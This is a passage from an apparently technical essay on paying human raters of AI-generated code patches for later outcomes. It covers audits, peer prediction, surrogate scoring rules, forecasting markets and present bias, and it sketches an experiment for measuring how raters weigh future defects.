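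They tested this on 90 people recruited through the research platform Prolific, who each answered nine questions about which of two AI responses was safer. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants got ordinary-looking golden questions. The others got the same two questions with added text identifying them as attention checks and giving the response to select.

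| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, by 11 points instead of 7, but with 45 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance. The experiment shows that people who pass golden questions tend to do better on other questions, which is useful for choosing raters. It provides little evidence that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn the same bonus.

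Golden questions chosen this way could even discourage foresight. A reward model learns from immediate judgments, so it may give a very high probability that tidy patch A is better than patch B. If that pair becomes a golden question, a rater who traces the code and picks B loses the bonus. Archived cases are better because somebody already knows what went wrong. To meet the certainty criterion, the payer should choose old patches whose defects a careful reader could have found, and exclude those that failed through bad luck.

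### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Auditors and archived cases are scarce, but most projects already have several people rate each item. Peer prediction uses these ratings to set pay by comparing each rater's answers with their colleagues'. The simplest version pays a fixed amount whenever two raters agree. If everyone else is careful and honest, a rater is usually most likely to agree with them by being careful and honest too.

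Raters can also agree without doing the work. Gao and colleagues point out that graders can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Raters of code can judge tidiness just as quickly. If everyone chooses the tidier patch, they always agree, and a rater who traces the code does more work and agrees with the others less often. Many peer-prediction rules try to prevent this by making honesty most profitable for the group. The paper proves that no such rule can guarantee this without detailed knowledge of what raters see, because the rule can't distinguish the information the payer wants from other information the raters have in common.

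Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, auditing some ratings and using peer comparison for the rest requires at least as many audits as paying a flat amount for unaudited work. The audit example shows why. Auditing 4.7% of ratings was enough when each agreement with the auditor earned $100. Now suppose the payer adds $1 for each unaudited rating that agrees with a colleague's, and all the colleagues are approving everything unread.

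A rater who approves everything collects the dollar every time. One who starts tracing the code approves only 77% of patches, so they lose an average of 23 cents per unaudited patch on top of the 70-cent effort. The payer now has to audit 6.1% of ratings to make tracing the code worthwhile. Even if all the raters could switch to careful work together, honest mistakes would make them disagree on 9.5% of patches, and the payer would need to audit 5.3% of ratings for them to be better off than when they all approved patches unread.

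Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* that this result is narrower than it sounds. They measure a peer-prediction rule by the share of work the payer would have to check against the truth to motivate raters equally well. In their simulations of 50 raters, paying for simple agreement motivated raters better than checking 60% of their work when effort was moderate. It did much worse when effort was low, because each rater's pay then depended on colleagues who were mostly guessing.

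Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three of Gao and colleagues' assumptions. First, Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, whereas Xu and colleagues pay raters according to their rank, which often produces more effort for the same money. Second, Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments, although a payer can reduce the number of audits by paying more for each, as in the *b*/*q* scheme. These two objections are fair. Third, Gao and colleagues assume that raters who make no effort all see the same worthless clue and can coordinate on it, while in the simulations such raters answer at random.

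The shared clue seems more realistic for raters of AI outputs. Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to notice could make for a very strong critique, and note that it is easier to judge whether a chatbot sounds authoritative than whether it is telling the truth. They credit Kong and Schoenebeck with one possible remedy, which is to pay careful raters for also predicting what hasty ones will say. A rater could then earn money for reporting that most people will prefer patch A but that B is better.

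### Community Notes

Some of the best field evidence on rewarding agreement comes from Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm publishes a note if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. From September 2022, contributors gained points when their ratings matched a note's eventual status and lost points when they didn't. The points weren't worth money, but new contributors needed enough of them before they could write notes.

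In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the algorithm had placed contributors on a scale according to whose notes they tended to like. After the change, the share of raters on the less populated side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained there also moved closer to the middle on average, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. People already active before the change shifted more than newcomers did, so new arrivals probably don't explain the whole shift.

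The researchers also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. The correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their position on the scale fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Relative to other contributors, those on the minority side also became 7.5 percentage points less likely to rate notes on controversial topics. Raters of AI outputs who can choose their tasks might similarly avoid patches where they expect to disagree with their colleagues.

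We would expect this pattern if people were conforming to protect their standing, but it doesn't prove that they were. The new rule applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time. The algorithm's predictions also became much less accurate overall, which could have weakened the correlation even if no one conformed.

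Alimohammadi and colleagues model a conforming contributor's rating as a weighted average of their own opinion and the consensus they expect. For example, a rater who sees a 30% risk in a patch and expects everyone else to say 5% might give their own view a weight of 0.4 and report 15%. Hiring more raters wouldn't correct this, because their reports would all lean towards the same expected consensus.

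As an alternative, they propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are predictable from their own past behaviour, even if they usually disagree with the majority. In a test on past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. No contributors were working under the new rule, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to it. The rule removes the penalty for disagreeing but doesn't reward being right, so a rater who always prefers the tidier patch would get a great deal of weight for being extremely predictable.

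### Scoring predictions against an imperfect signal

A payer may have an early but often wrong signal for every patch, such as a warning from an automated test. Paying raters for predicting the warning would teach them to predict warnings rather than defects. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to correct for this if the payer knows how often the signal is wrong.

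Let *p* be the rater's reported probability of a defect. *S*(*p*, 1) is what a proper scoring rule would pay if a defect appeared, and *S*(*p*, 0) what it would pay if none did. The signal *z* is 1 if the test flags the patch and 0 otherwise. It misses a share *e*₁ of defective patches and wrongly flags a share *e*₀ of sound ones. If the test flags the patch, the payer pays

$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1) - e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

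and if it doesn't, the payer pays the mirror image:

$$\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,0) - e_0\,S(p,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

To see why this works, take a patch that really is defective. The test flags it with probability 1 − *e*₁ and misses it with probability *e*₁. Multiplying the two payments by those probabilities and adding them makes the *S*(*p*, 0) terms cancel. What remains is

$$\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0) - e_1 e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\,S(p,1) = S(p,1)$$

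because the numerator also simplifies to 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁. The same calculation for a sound patch gives *S*(*p*, 0). On average, the rater earns exactly what they would have earned if the payer had waited for the outcome, so an honest report is still best.

Suppose the test catches 60% of defective patches (*e*₁ = 0.4) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones (*e*₀ = 0.1). Under the quadratic rule, a rater who reports a 30% chance of failure would eventually earn 51 cents per dollar at stake if the patch failed and 91 cents if it held up. The surrogate rule pays 19 cents today if the test flags the patch and 99 cents if it doesn't. For a defective patch, the rater therefore earns 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 99 = 51 cents on average, the same as under the quadratic rule. The gap between the two payments doubles from 40 cents to 80 because the formula divides by 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁, which is 0.5 here. If *e*₀ and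 *e*₁ added up to 0.9, the gap would be ten times the original 40 cents. If they added up to 1, the test would be worthless because it would flag defective and sound patches equally often.

If the payer uses the wrong error rates, raters no longer do best by being honest. Let *f* be the chance that the test flags a particular patch. The report that earns the most is then

$$p = \frac{f-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

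where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the rates in the payer's formula. Suppose the test really catches only 30% of defective patches, not 60%. It then flags a patch with a 30% risk 16% of the time, and the rater's best report is 12%.

Error rates that are right on average can also go wrong for individual patches. Suppose two-thirds of defects are quick to appear and one-third are slow. The test catches 85% of the quick ones but flags slow ones only 10% of the time, no more often than sound patches. Overall, it catches 60%, exactly as the payer's formula assumes. But consider what a rater who can tell the two kinds apart should report for three patches that each have a 30% risk:

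| Kind of defect | Chance of a flag | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 32.5% | 45% |
| Usual mix | 25% | 30% |
| Slow | 10% | 0% |

The rater earns the most by exaggerating quick defects and denying slow ones. A payer who wants raters to notice slow defects would need separate error rates for them. Even those wouldn't help in this example, because the test can't distinguish a slow defect from no defect.

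### When every rater misses the same defect

Liu and Chen don't need a separate signal. They use another rater's answer as *z* and estimate the error rates from how often raters agree. The payer counts how often one rater reports a defect, how often two raters of the same patch both do, and how often three all do. Given enough patches, these three figures determine both error rates and the share of defective patches. The payer only has to know in advance whether defective or sound patches are more common. Without that fact, it couldn't tell honest raters from raters who had all reversed their answers.

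The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. This assumption fails when they all miss the same late problems. Suppose that out of 1,000 patches, 100 have a defect that shows up early and 100 have one that shows up late. Each rater spots 90% of the early defects and none of the late ones, and never raises a false alarm. One rater reports a defect in 9% of patches, two raters both report one in 8.1%, and three all report one in 7.3%.

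The payer would see the same figures if there were no slow defects. Using this method, the payer would conclude that 10% of patches are defective and that raters miss 10% of those, when in fact 20% are defective and raters miss 55% of them. Collecting more ratings would only make the payer more confident in the wrong answer. A rater who noticed a slow defect and reported it would lose money, because every colleague would say the patch was sound. The payer could learn from old outcomes that 20% of patches usually fail, and so that the estimate was too low, but not which patches the raters had misjudged.

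### Forecasting replications before anyone runs them

The largest trial of these ideas was SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2019. It asked people to judge whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study with new data. Replications are slow and expensive, so the programme could check only a small share of the claims. Replication Markets, one of the two teams collecting human judgments, described its design partway through the programme (Liu, Gordon and colleagues 2020, *Replication Markets*).

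Forecasters first gave their estimates in a survey and then traded for two weeks in a market. A typical contract in such a market pays $1 if the replication succeeds, so its price estimates the probability of success. SCORE planned about 250 replications, including those that reused existing data. The design paid only on claims selected for replication and divided each payoff by the claim's probability of selection, as Chen and colleagues recommend for options chosen at random. At a selection rate of 5%, a $1 contract would pay $20. Audit pay uses the same calculation, with an audit in place of the replication.

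The results took about a year to arrive, and the team worried that forecasters would lose interest. It therefore applied surrogate scoring to the survey answers and gave monthly prizes to the top scorers in each of 30 batches of claims. Liu, Gordon and colleagues report that participation rose after the prizes began, but they give no figures for the increase and had no comparison group. They also found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score closely matched the market prices. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same community produced both, and any error common in that community would appear in both.

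Prizes for the top scorers can also encourage exaggeration because, as Xu and colleagues note, a more variable score may improve the chance of winning. Suppose 20 forecasters agree about every claim in a batch, including one that they think has a 60% chance of replicating. If they all report honestly, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of the prize. If one forecaster reports 100% for that claim, her average quadratic score on it falls by 16 cents per dollar at stake, but her chance of the prize rises to 60% because she wins outright if the claim replicates. Replication Markets based its monthly scores on other forecasters' answers, so the safest way to exaggerate would have been toward the expected consensus. Whether anyone did this is unknown. Adding random noise to the scores can restore honesty, but may also weaken the incentive to work hard.

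The results appeared in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), Replication Markets predicted replication outcomes correctly 78% of the time. The other team, repliCATS, which had people discuss the claims in structured groups, was right 76% of the time. Each figure uses the measure on which that method scored highest. Replication succeeded for 49% of the 164 papers tested, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. None of the three automated methods in the programme was consistently effective.

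People can therefore judge some outcomes reasonably well long before they are known, which is necessary for any scheme that pays raters early. It is less clear whether the payments helped, because SCORE's published accuracy figures don't compare paid forecasters with unpaid ones. In four earlier projects covering 104 findings, markets predicted 73% of the results correctly, and surveys that offered no reward for accuracy did somewhat worse. But the markets ran after the surveys and let forecasters see each other's prices, which could explain the difference even if the money had no effect.

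## Testing whether outcome pay changes how raters weigh the future

If a payer introduces a deferred bonus and raters start choosing patch B more often, the raters may be giving later costs more weight, reading the code more carefully, or choosing B because it now pays better. The payer needs to distinguish these explanations to predict how raters will judge outputs that carry no bonus. No published experiment appears to have done this with raters of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from studies of when people prefer to work or be paid, and from studies of bonuses for people who check AI outputs or use AI advice.

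### Estimating *d* from choices

Raters don't always make the same choice when they see the same pair, so researchers have to model the probability of each choice. Let Δ*V* be the extra value of patch A now, and Δ*C* its extra expected cost later. In the earlier example, these are 3 and 5. A simple model is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = k\,(\Delta V - d\,\Delta C)$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater chooses A. It is zero when the rater is equally likely to choose either patch and rises as A becomes more likely. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with each patch's score split into value now and cost later.

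The number *k* measures how consistently the rater follows that score. If *d* is 0.4, the bracket comes to 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, so A looks slightly better. Among raters who all give later drawbacks this same weight, one with a *k* of 0.2 chooses A 55% of the time, one with a *k* of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a *k* of 5 chooses it over 99% of the time.

To estimate *d*, researchers show raters many pairs and fit a logistic regression of the raters' choices on Δ*V* and Δ*C*. The coefficient on Δ*V* estimates *k*, and the coefficient on Δ*C* estimates −*kd*. Dividing the second coefficient by the first and changing the sign gives *d*. For example, if the coefficients are 0.8 and −0.4, *d* is 0.5.

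A single pair isn't enough to determine both *k* and *d*. A rater who chooses A 73% of the time might have a *k* of 1 and a *d* of 0.4, or a *k* of 2 and a *d* of 0.5. A second pair, in which A is again worth 3 more now but only 2 less later, distinguishes these cases. The rater would choose A 90% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

Counting how often raters choose B would be simpler, but the count also depends on *k*. Suppose a bonus makes a rater more consistent, doubling *k* from 0.5 to 1, and leaves *d* at 0.8. The share of B choices rises from 62% to 73%, which looks like greater concern for the future. If *d* had been 0.4 throughout, the same increase in *k* would have lowered the share from 38% to 27%, and the rater would have seemed to become more short-sighted.

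Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent ratings in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions, so low consistency isn't always random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some recorded ratings aren't preferences. For a rater with a *k* near zero, *d* is the ratio of two numbers near zero and means very little. Researchers should still keep such raters in the analysis, because a bonus may change who is inconsistent, and dropping them would leave the groups no longer comparable.

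### Steady discounting and present bias

A low *d* at 90 days could come from steady discounting, where each extra month reduces the weight by the same proportion. It could also come from present bias, where the weight drops sharply for anything that isn't immediate and then declines slowly. In a common formula that combines the two, the weight on an outcome *t* months away is *β* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *β* is the one-off drop and *g* is the monthly factor.

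Here are two raters who give the same weight to a defect after 90 days:

| Defect appears after | Steady discounting (*β* = 1, *g* = 0.80) | Present bias (*β* = 0.6, *g* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 90 days | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 180 days | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Researchers couldn't tell these raters apart using only 90-day defects. With several delays, they can estimate a separate *d* for each delay and see which pattern the estimates follow. The difference matters to a payer because the steady discounter is the better judge of defects that appear within a month, while the present-biased rater is better at judging those that take six months.

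Researchers can also postpone the release of the chosen patch, which delays both its value and its later cost. If the developer will release the patch today, both raters prefer A because their *d* is below 0.6. If the release is a month away, the present-biased rater multiplies both the value and the cost by 0.6, so that factor cancels out. Only the steady discount remains, which makes this rater's *d* 0.95³, or about 0.86, and the rater switches to B. The steady discounter still chooses A.

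Neither method is enough if raters neglect defects for reasons unrelated to time. Raters can be certain that a patch is tidy, but defects are uncertain and hard to see no matter when they appear. Researchers therefore need to compare delayed defects with otherwise identical ones that would appear on the first day. If a rater gives a weight of 0.7 to a first-day crash and 0.6 to an equally likely and damaging crash after 90 days, only the difference of 0.1 is due to the delay.

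### Choices about work and money

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013), recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, they divided them again. Each task they did in the second week replaced between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in the third, depending on the question. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in the seventh week, regardless of how they had divided the tasks.

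The 80 participants in the main analysis first assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week, but cut this to 24.1 when that week arrived. Much as one would estimate *d*, the researchers estimated present bias from the ratio of two coefficients, one for the effect of deciding on the day itself and one for the effect of changing the exchange rate between weeks. This gave a *β* of 0.89 for work.

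The same people also divided $20 between earlier and later dates, and for money *β* was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays the analysis included. They still discounted later money by 40% to 140% a year. Extrapolating those rates to 90 days gives a *D* of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, well above the loan officers' range. They were willing to wait seven weeks for most of their pay, so they were probably more patient than most raters.

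Individuals' present bias over money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias over work (−0.05). A rater's willingness to wait for a bonus is therefore a poor predictor of whether that rater will put off tedious checks. This matters for measuring *d* because tracing a patch through the program is immediate work. A rater may intend to trace tomorrow's patches but skim them when tomorrow comes, and this would look like indifference to later defects.

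Asking raters to commit in advance might help. In the fourth week of their study, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their advance plan or their later revision was more likely to count. When the choice was free, 59% favoured the advance plan, and this group had shown more present bias in the earlier weeks than the other participants. But hardly anyone would give up even 25 cents to make the advance plan more likely to count.

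Later work suggests that present bias over effort is common but usually modest. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles and found present bias on average, with signs that researchers had somewhat over-reported it. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) summarizes the corrected average as between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort, with no evidence of present bias for money. The result for money may depend on what counts as immediate. *How Soon is Now?*, which reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, points out that many studies slightly delayed even their earliest payments, which could have hidden a preference for immediate cash.

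In his own experiment, Reddinger found that the way researchers pay participants can also change the estimate of present bias. He asked 180 online workers to divide 360 short counting tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday, first two days ahead and then on the day itself. Many experiments ask for several decisions and carry out one at random. When each decision had a 10% chance of counting, *β* was 1.01, meaning no present bias. When workers knew that their decision would count, *β* was 0.58. The second figure is less precise, because it relies on only two decisions per person, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. An experiment that paid raters on one randomly chosen patch might therefore miss present bias that would appear in ordinary work.

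None of these studies measured *d*. Their participants made decisions about their own work and money, while a rater who approves a fragile patch leaves someone else to deal with the problems it causes. The studies are more useful for their methods and as evidence that a person's patience may vary with the kind of decision.

### Other reasons for a higher *d*

A rater may give later costs full weight but see only half of the true difference in risk. Suppose patch A's risk is 30% and patch B's is 5%, but the rater estimates them at 20% and 7.5%. Patch A then looks worth 10 − 4 = 6 and patch B 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, so the rater prefers A. A researcher who knew the true risks and fitted the model to many such choices would conclude that *d* was 0.5. If the rater later learned to see the whole difference, the measured *d* would rise to 1, although the rater's concern for the future had not changed.

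A bonus can raise the measured *d* in a different way. Let *v* be the share of the true difference in risk that the rater sees, *b* the bonus lost if the patch fails, and *H* the cost of a defect to the developer. Let *m* be how much value to the developer the rater would sacrifice for an extra dollar of pay today. If choices depend on both the developer's costs and the rater's own pay, the model estimates

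$$d_{\text{measured}} = v\left(d + \frac{m\,D\,b}{H}\right)$$

Under flat pay, *b* is zero and the last term disappears. Suppose *v* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.5, so that the measured *d* is 0.40. At least three different changes would raise it to 0.50:

| What changed | *v* | *d* | Bonus term | Measured *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat pay) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The rater sees the full difference in risk | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
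| The rater cares more about later costs | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The rater wants the bonus | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

A payer may not mind which of these happens while the bonus lasts, because the rater's choices improve equally either way. The choices differ once the bonus ends or the rater moves to outputs that will never earn outcome pay.

The formula can also be used to separate the effect of the bonus from greater concern for the developer. A fixed bonus gives raters the same reason to avoid a trivial defect as a disastrous one, so the bonus term shrinks as the defect's cost rises. If the term is 0.5 for a defect that costs 20, it is 2 for one that costs 5 and 0.1 for one that costs 100. Greater concern for the developer would raise *d* by the same amount for all three. Varying the delay provides another test. If the bonus raises the measured *d* by 0.5 when paid at once and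 by 0.4 when paid after 90 days, the raters' *D* is the second increase divided by the first, or 0.8. This assumes that raters see the risks equally well in both cases.

More effort mostly affects *d* through *v*, because a rater who traces more patches sees more of the risk. The loan officers also bought more information under strong incentives, so extra effort is a likely explanation for any rise in *d*. Researchers can correct for this by asking raters to estimate the risks and using those estimates to calculate Δ*C*. The rater who thought the risks were 20% and 7.5% would then have a measured *d* of 1, which is the correct value.

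However, raters may adjust the risks they report to suit the payment rule. If the rule rewards exaggeration and a rater who believes the gap is 25 percentage points reports 50, a true *d* of 1 will look like 0.5. Researchers should therefore pay for the estimates separately under a proper scoring rule and settle every payment on the same date, so that *D* cancels out. Careless estimates also bias *d*, usually downwards, because random errors weaken the apparent link between risk and choice. A bonus could then raise the measured *d* even if it only made raters report their estimates more carefully. Asking for some estimates twice would show how large the errors are.

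Some influences on raters' choices have little to do with risk. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that people who rate AI responses tend to prefer those that agree with them and overestimate how factual assertive responses are. If the riskier patches in an experiment also came with more confident explanations, a preference for confidence would look like a low *d*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that ratings also shift with the rater's state during the work. For example, a rater on a bonus scheme who works longer hours might make more choices while tired. Researchers should therefore balance explanations across risky and safe patches and record when raters make each choice.

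### Bonuses for judging AI outputs

Many studies have paid people bonuses for making good decisions with AI assistance. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of such payments, found that most bonuses depended on performance, which researchers usually measured as accuracy. These studies show whether people who judge AI outputs respond to bonuses, but not how they weigh a later harm against an immediate benefit, because each answer is either right or wrong.

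Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to check sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot for factual errors. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, raters working without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the subset of these sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, the unassisted raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. These were probably the harder sentences, so the result would be encouraging if it held up, but it was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons. The bonus also didn't stop raters from trusting the fact-checker too much when they could see its reasoning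 and verdict.

Practice seems to have mattered more. Unassisted raters from the same pool, working without any bonus, improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences between the first and last rounds of the study. A company that compared ratings before and after introducing outcome pay might credit the pay with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the closest thing to a deferred bonus. Its 192 participants each questioned a chatbot to help them answer four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Afterwards, the researchers had an AI model imitate each person's questioning strategy on 72 similar questions. All participants could earn £6 if their strategy raised the model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, but only half knew about this bonus. Knowing about it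 had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

This is weak evidence against deferred bonuses. Participants had little idea what kind of questioning would help another model, whereas a rater who can see that patch A might crash has a much clearer idea of how to earn a bonus. Nobody earned the £6 bonus, although one person came within 0.1 points, and participants were already receiving about £18 for the session.

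Recchia and colleagues ran a second study in two waves, in which freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Freelancers in both waves earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, with no further guidance, accuracy was 74% in both waves. The large bonus produced no visible improvement, but the instructions also changed between the waves, so this wasn't a clean test of its effect.

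Other bonuses have changed behaviour dramatically without doing much for accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the fact that accepting AI advice is easy and solving a problem yourself takes effort. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, *h* the person's chance, *c* the cost of the effort and *R* the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer. A person who wants to earn the most should accept the advice whenever

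$$a \ge h - \frac{c}{R}$$

If someone solves 80% of problems correctly, would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving one, and earns 6 pence for each right answer, they should accept advice that is right only 64% of the time. Paying them an extra 1.25 pence for each problem they solve correctly on their own would remove this bias towards less accurate advice, because the bonus would make up for the effort on average (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

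The researchers tested bonuses of this kind on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they solved the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence on it.

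| Group | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The fall in reliance on the AI is convincing, but the differences in accuracy, which the paper reports as highly significant, are not. The reported gain in the third group is 0.09 standard deviations, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a *t* of about 0.5. The method of weighting participants may have made the sample seem much larger than it was. The same problem affects the paper's most promising result, that accuracy in the third group rose from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually judge better than the AI.

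Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then submitting the AI's answer. By the paper's measure, these matching answers made up 45.4% of cases in the group with a bonus on every image, compared with 17.3% in the group without one. Some participants may have reached the same answer honestly, but several said they had done it for the money. Raters on outcome pay could also learn to pick whichever patch looks dull and cautious. If such patches tend to be safer, the raters' measured *d* might rise even though they had stopped judging the code.

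No published study appears to have estimated *d* for people who rate AI outputs, under flat pay or any form of outcome pay. Holstein and colleagues could pay immediately because they already knew the right answers, and they note that it is harder to base pay on outcomes that take a long time to appear. RLHS involved later outcomes, but nobody's pay depended on them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

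A convincing test could use archived patches whose outcomes the researchers already know. Each pair would come with a card giving each patch's current value, the cost of any defect and the date it would appear. For half the pairs, the card would also give the risks, so raters couldn't raise their *d* by reading the code better. For the other half, raters would have to judge the risks from the code and report them separately.

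To calculate Δ*C*, the researchers would need to know each patch's risk, since its outcome is a poor substitute. Suppose half the patches have a 30% risk and half a 5% risk. Differences in risk then account for only about 11% of the variation in outcomes, and the rest is luck. If the researchers used outcomes instead, a rater who gave later costs full weight would appear to have a *d* of about 0.1. They could avoid this by building patches from templates with known failure rates, or by asking experts with full access to the project's history to estimate the risks.

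All raters would first judge some pairs under flat pay, to establish where they started. The researchers would then assign them at random to six groups:

| Group | Extra pay | What raters learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | None | Nothing |
| Feedback | None | Outcomes |
| Prompt bonus | $10 if the chosen patch lasts 90 days, paid at once | Outcomes |
| Late bonus | The same $10, paid 90 days later | Outcomes |
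| Scoring rule | For accurate risk estimates, paid at once | Outcomes |
| Audit | For agreeing with an expert, paid at once | The expert's verdicts |

In the last phase, all raters would return to flat pay, receive no further feedback, and know that their choices could not earn a bonus. All groups would receive identical instructions about how much defects matter to the developer. Otherwise, raters would also learn from the bonus what the developer wants, and that alone might change their choices.

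The four groups that learn outcomes should learn them at the same time, even though one is paid later. The flat-pay group would show the effect of practice, and the feedback group would show the effect of learning outcomes. Comparing the feedback and prompt-bonus groups would show the effect of the bonus, and comparing the two bonus groups would show the effect of delaying it.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

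| Explanation | *d* when the card gives the risks | Raters' own risk estimates | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters want the bonus | Rises, but less if the bonus is late | No change | *d* returns to its starting level |
| Raters work harder | No change | More accurate | Accuracy falls back |
| Raters learn from outcomes | No change | More accurate, even without a bonus | Accuracy stays higher |
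| Raters care more about later costs | Rises, perhaps even without a bonus | No change | *d* stays higher |

Several of these could happen at once, so the experiment needs both kinds of pairs. The scoring-rule group would be especially informative because its members are paid only for their risk estimates, not for their choices between patches. If their *d* rose for pairs with known risks, the money couldn't be the direct cause.

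The audit group could test whether raters adopt whatever standard they are paid to match. The researchers could split this group in half, telling one subgroup that the expert gives later defects full weight and the other that the expert gives them half weight. If the raters' *d* moved towards 1 in the first subgroup and 0.5 in the second, then returned to its starting level in the last phase, they were probably matching the expert to get paid.

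A *d* that stayed higher in the last phase would not prove that raters had come to care more, because they might be acting out of habit or guessing that the client still preferred cautious choices. Testing them on a different kind of output, such as financial advice for a new client, would help rule out these explanations. Alternatively, *d* might fall below its starting level if the bonus had led raters to think of defects as something they were paid extra to worry about.

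Feedback can also mislead raters, since patch A lasts 90 days seven times out of ten. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studied how people playing a series of games with several AI advisers changed their strategy after each game's result. Researchers could do the same here by comparing each rater's choices just after a failure with those just after a success. A rater who avoids every risky patch for an hour after one crash is reacting to luck, and pooling all the choices could make this reaction look like a higher *d*.

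The experiment would have to be large. If the change in *d* between the first two phases has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters, the researchers would need about 100 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 between two groups. They would need almost 400 per group to distinguish a rise of 0.5 under the prompt bonus from a rise of 0.4 under the late bonus. Even with 100 raters per group, each reading code for 30 hours at $60 an hour, wages alone would come to more than $1 million.

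A much cheaper first version could use only the pairs with known risks, which take a minute or two each. It could show whether *d* depends on the delay, whether a bonus raises it, and whether any increase lasts after the bonuses stop, but not whether bonuses make raters read code more carefully.

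## How much chance enters the pay

Even a careful rater approves some patches that later fail, and most of a careless rater's approvals hold up. Suppose 10% of careful raters' approvals and 15% of careless raters' approvals later fail, and half of all raters are careless. One failed approval raises the chance that the rater is careless from 50% to 60%, and one that holds up lowers it to about 49%. Even ten outcomes don't reliably distinguish careful raters from careless ones. A careful rater has a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten approvals, and a careless rater has a 20% chance of none.

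### How many outcomes a payer needs

Suppose the payer sets a standard of 10% and wants to identify raters whose approvals fail 15% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly flagging someone who just meets the standard, and wants an 80% chance of catching someone at 15%. The number of settled approvals it needs per rater is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

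where *p*₀ is the standard and *p*₁ the worse rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer here is about 250. A rater at the standard would average 25 failures in 250 approvals, a worse one would average 37.5, and the payer would flag anyone with 33 or more.

The next table also gives the working time, assuming that each comparison takes half an hour and that somebody merges every chosen patch:

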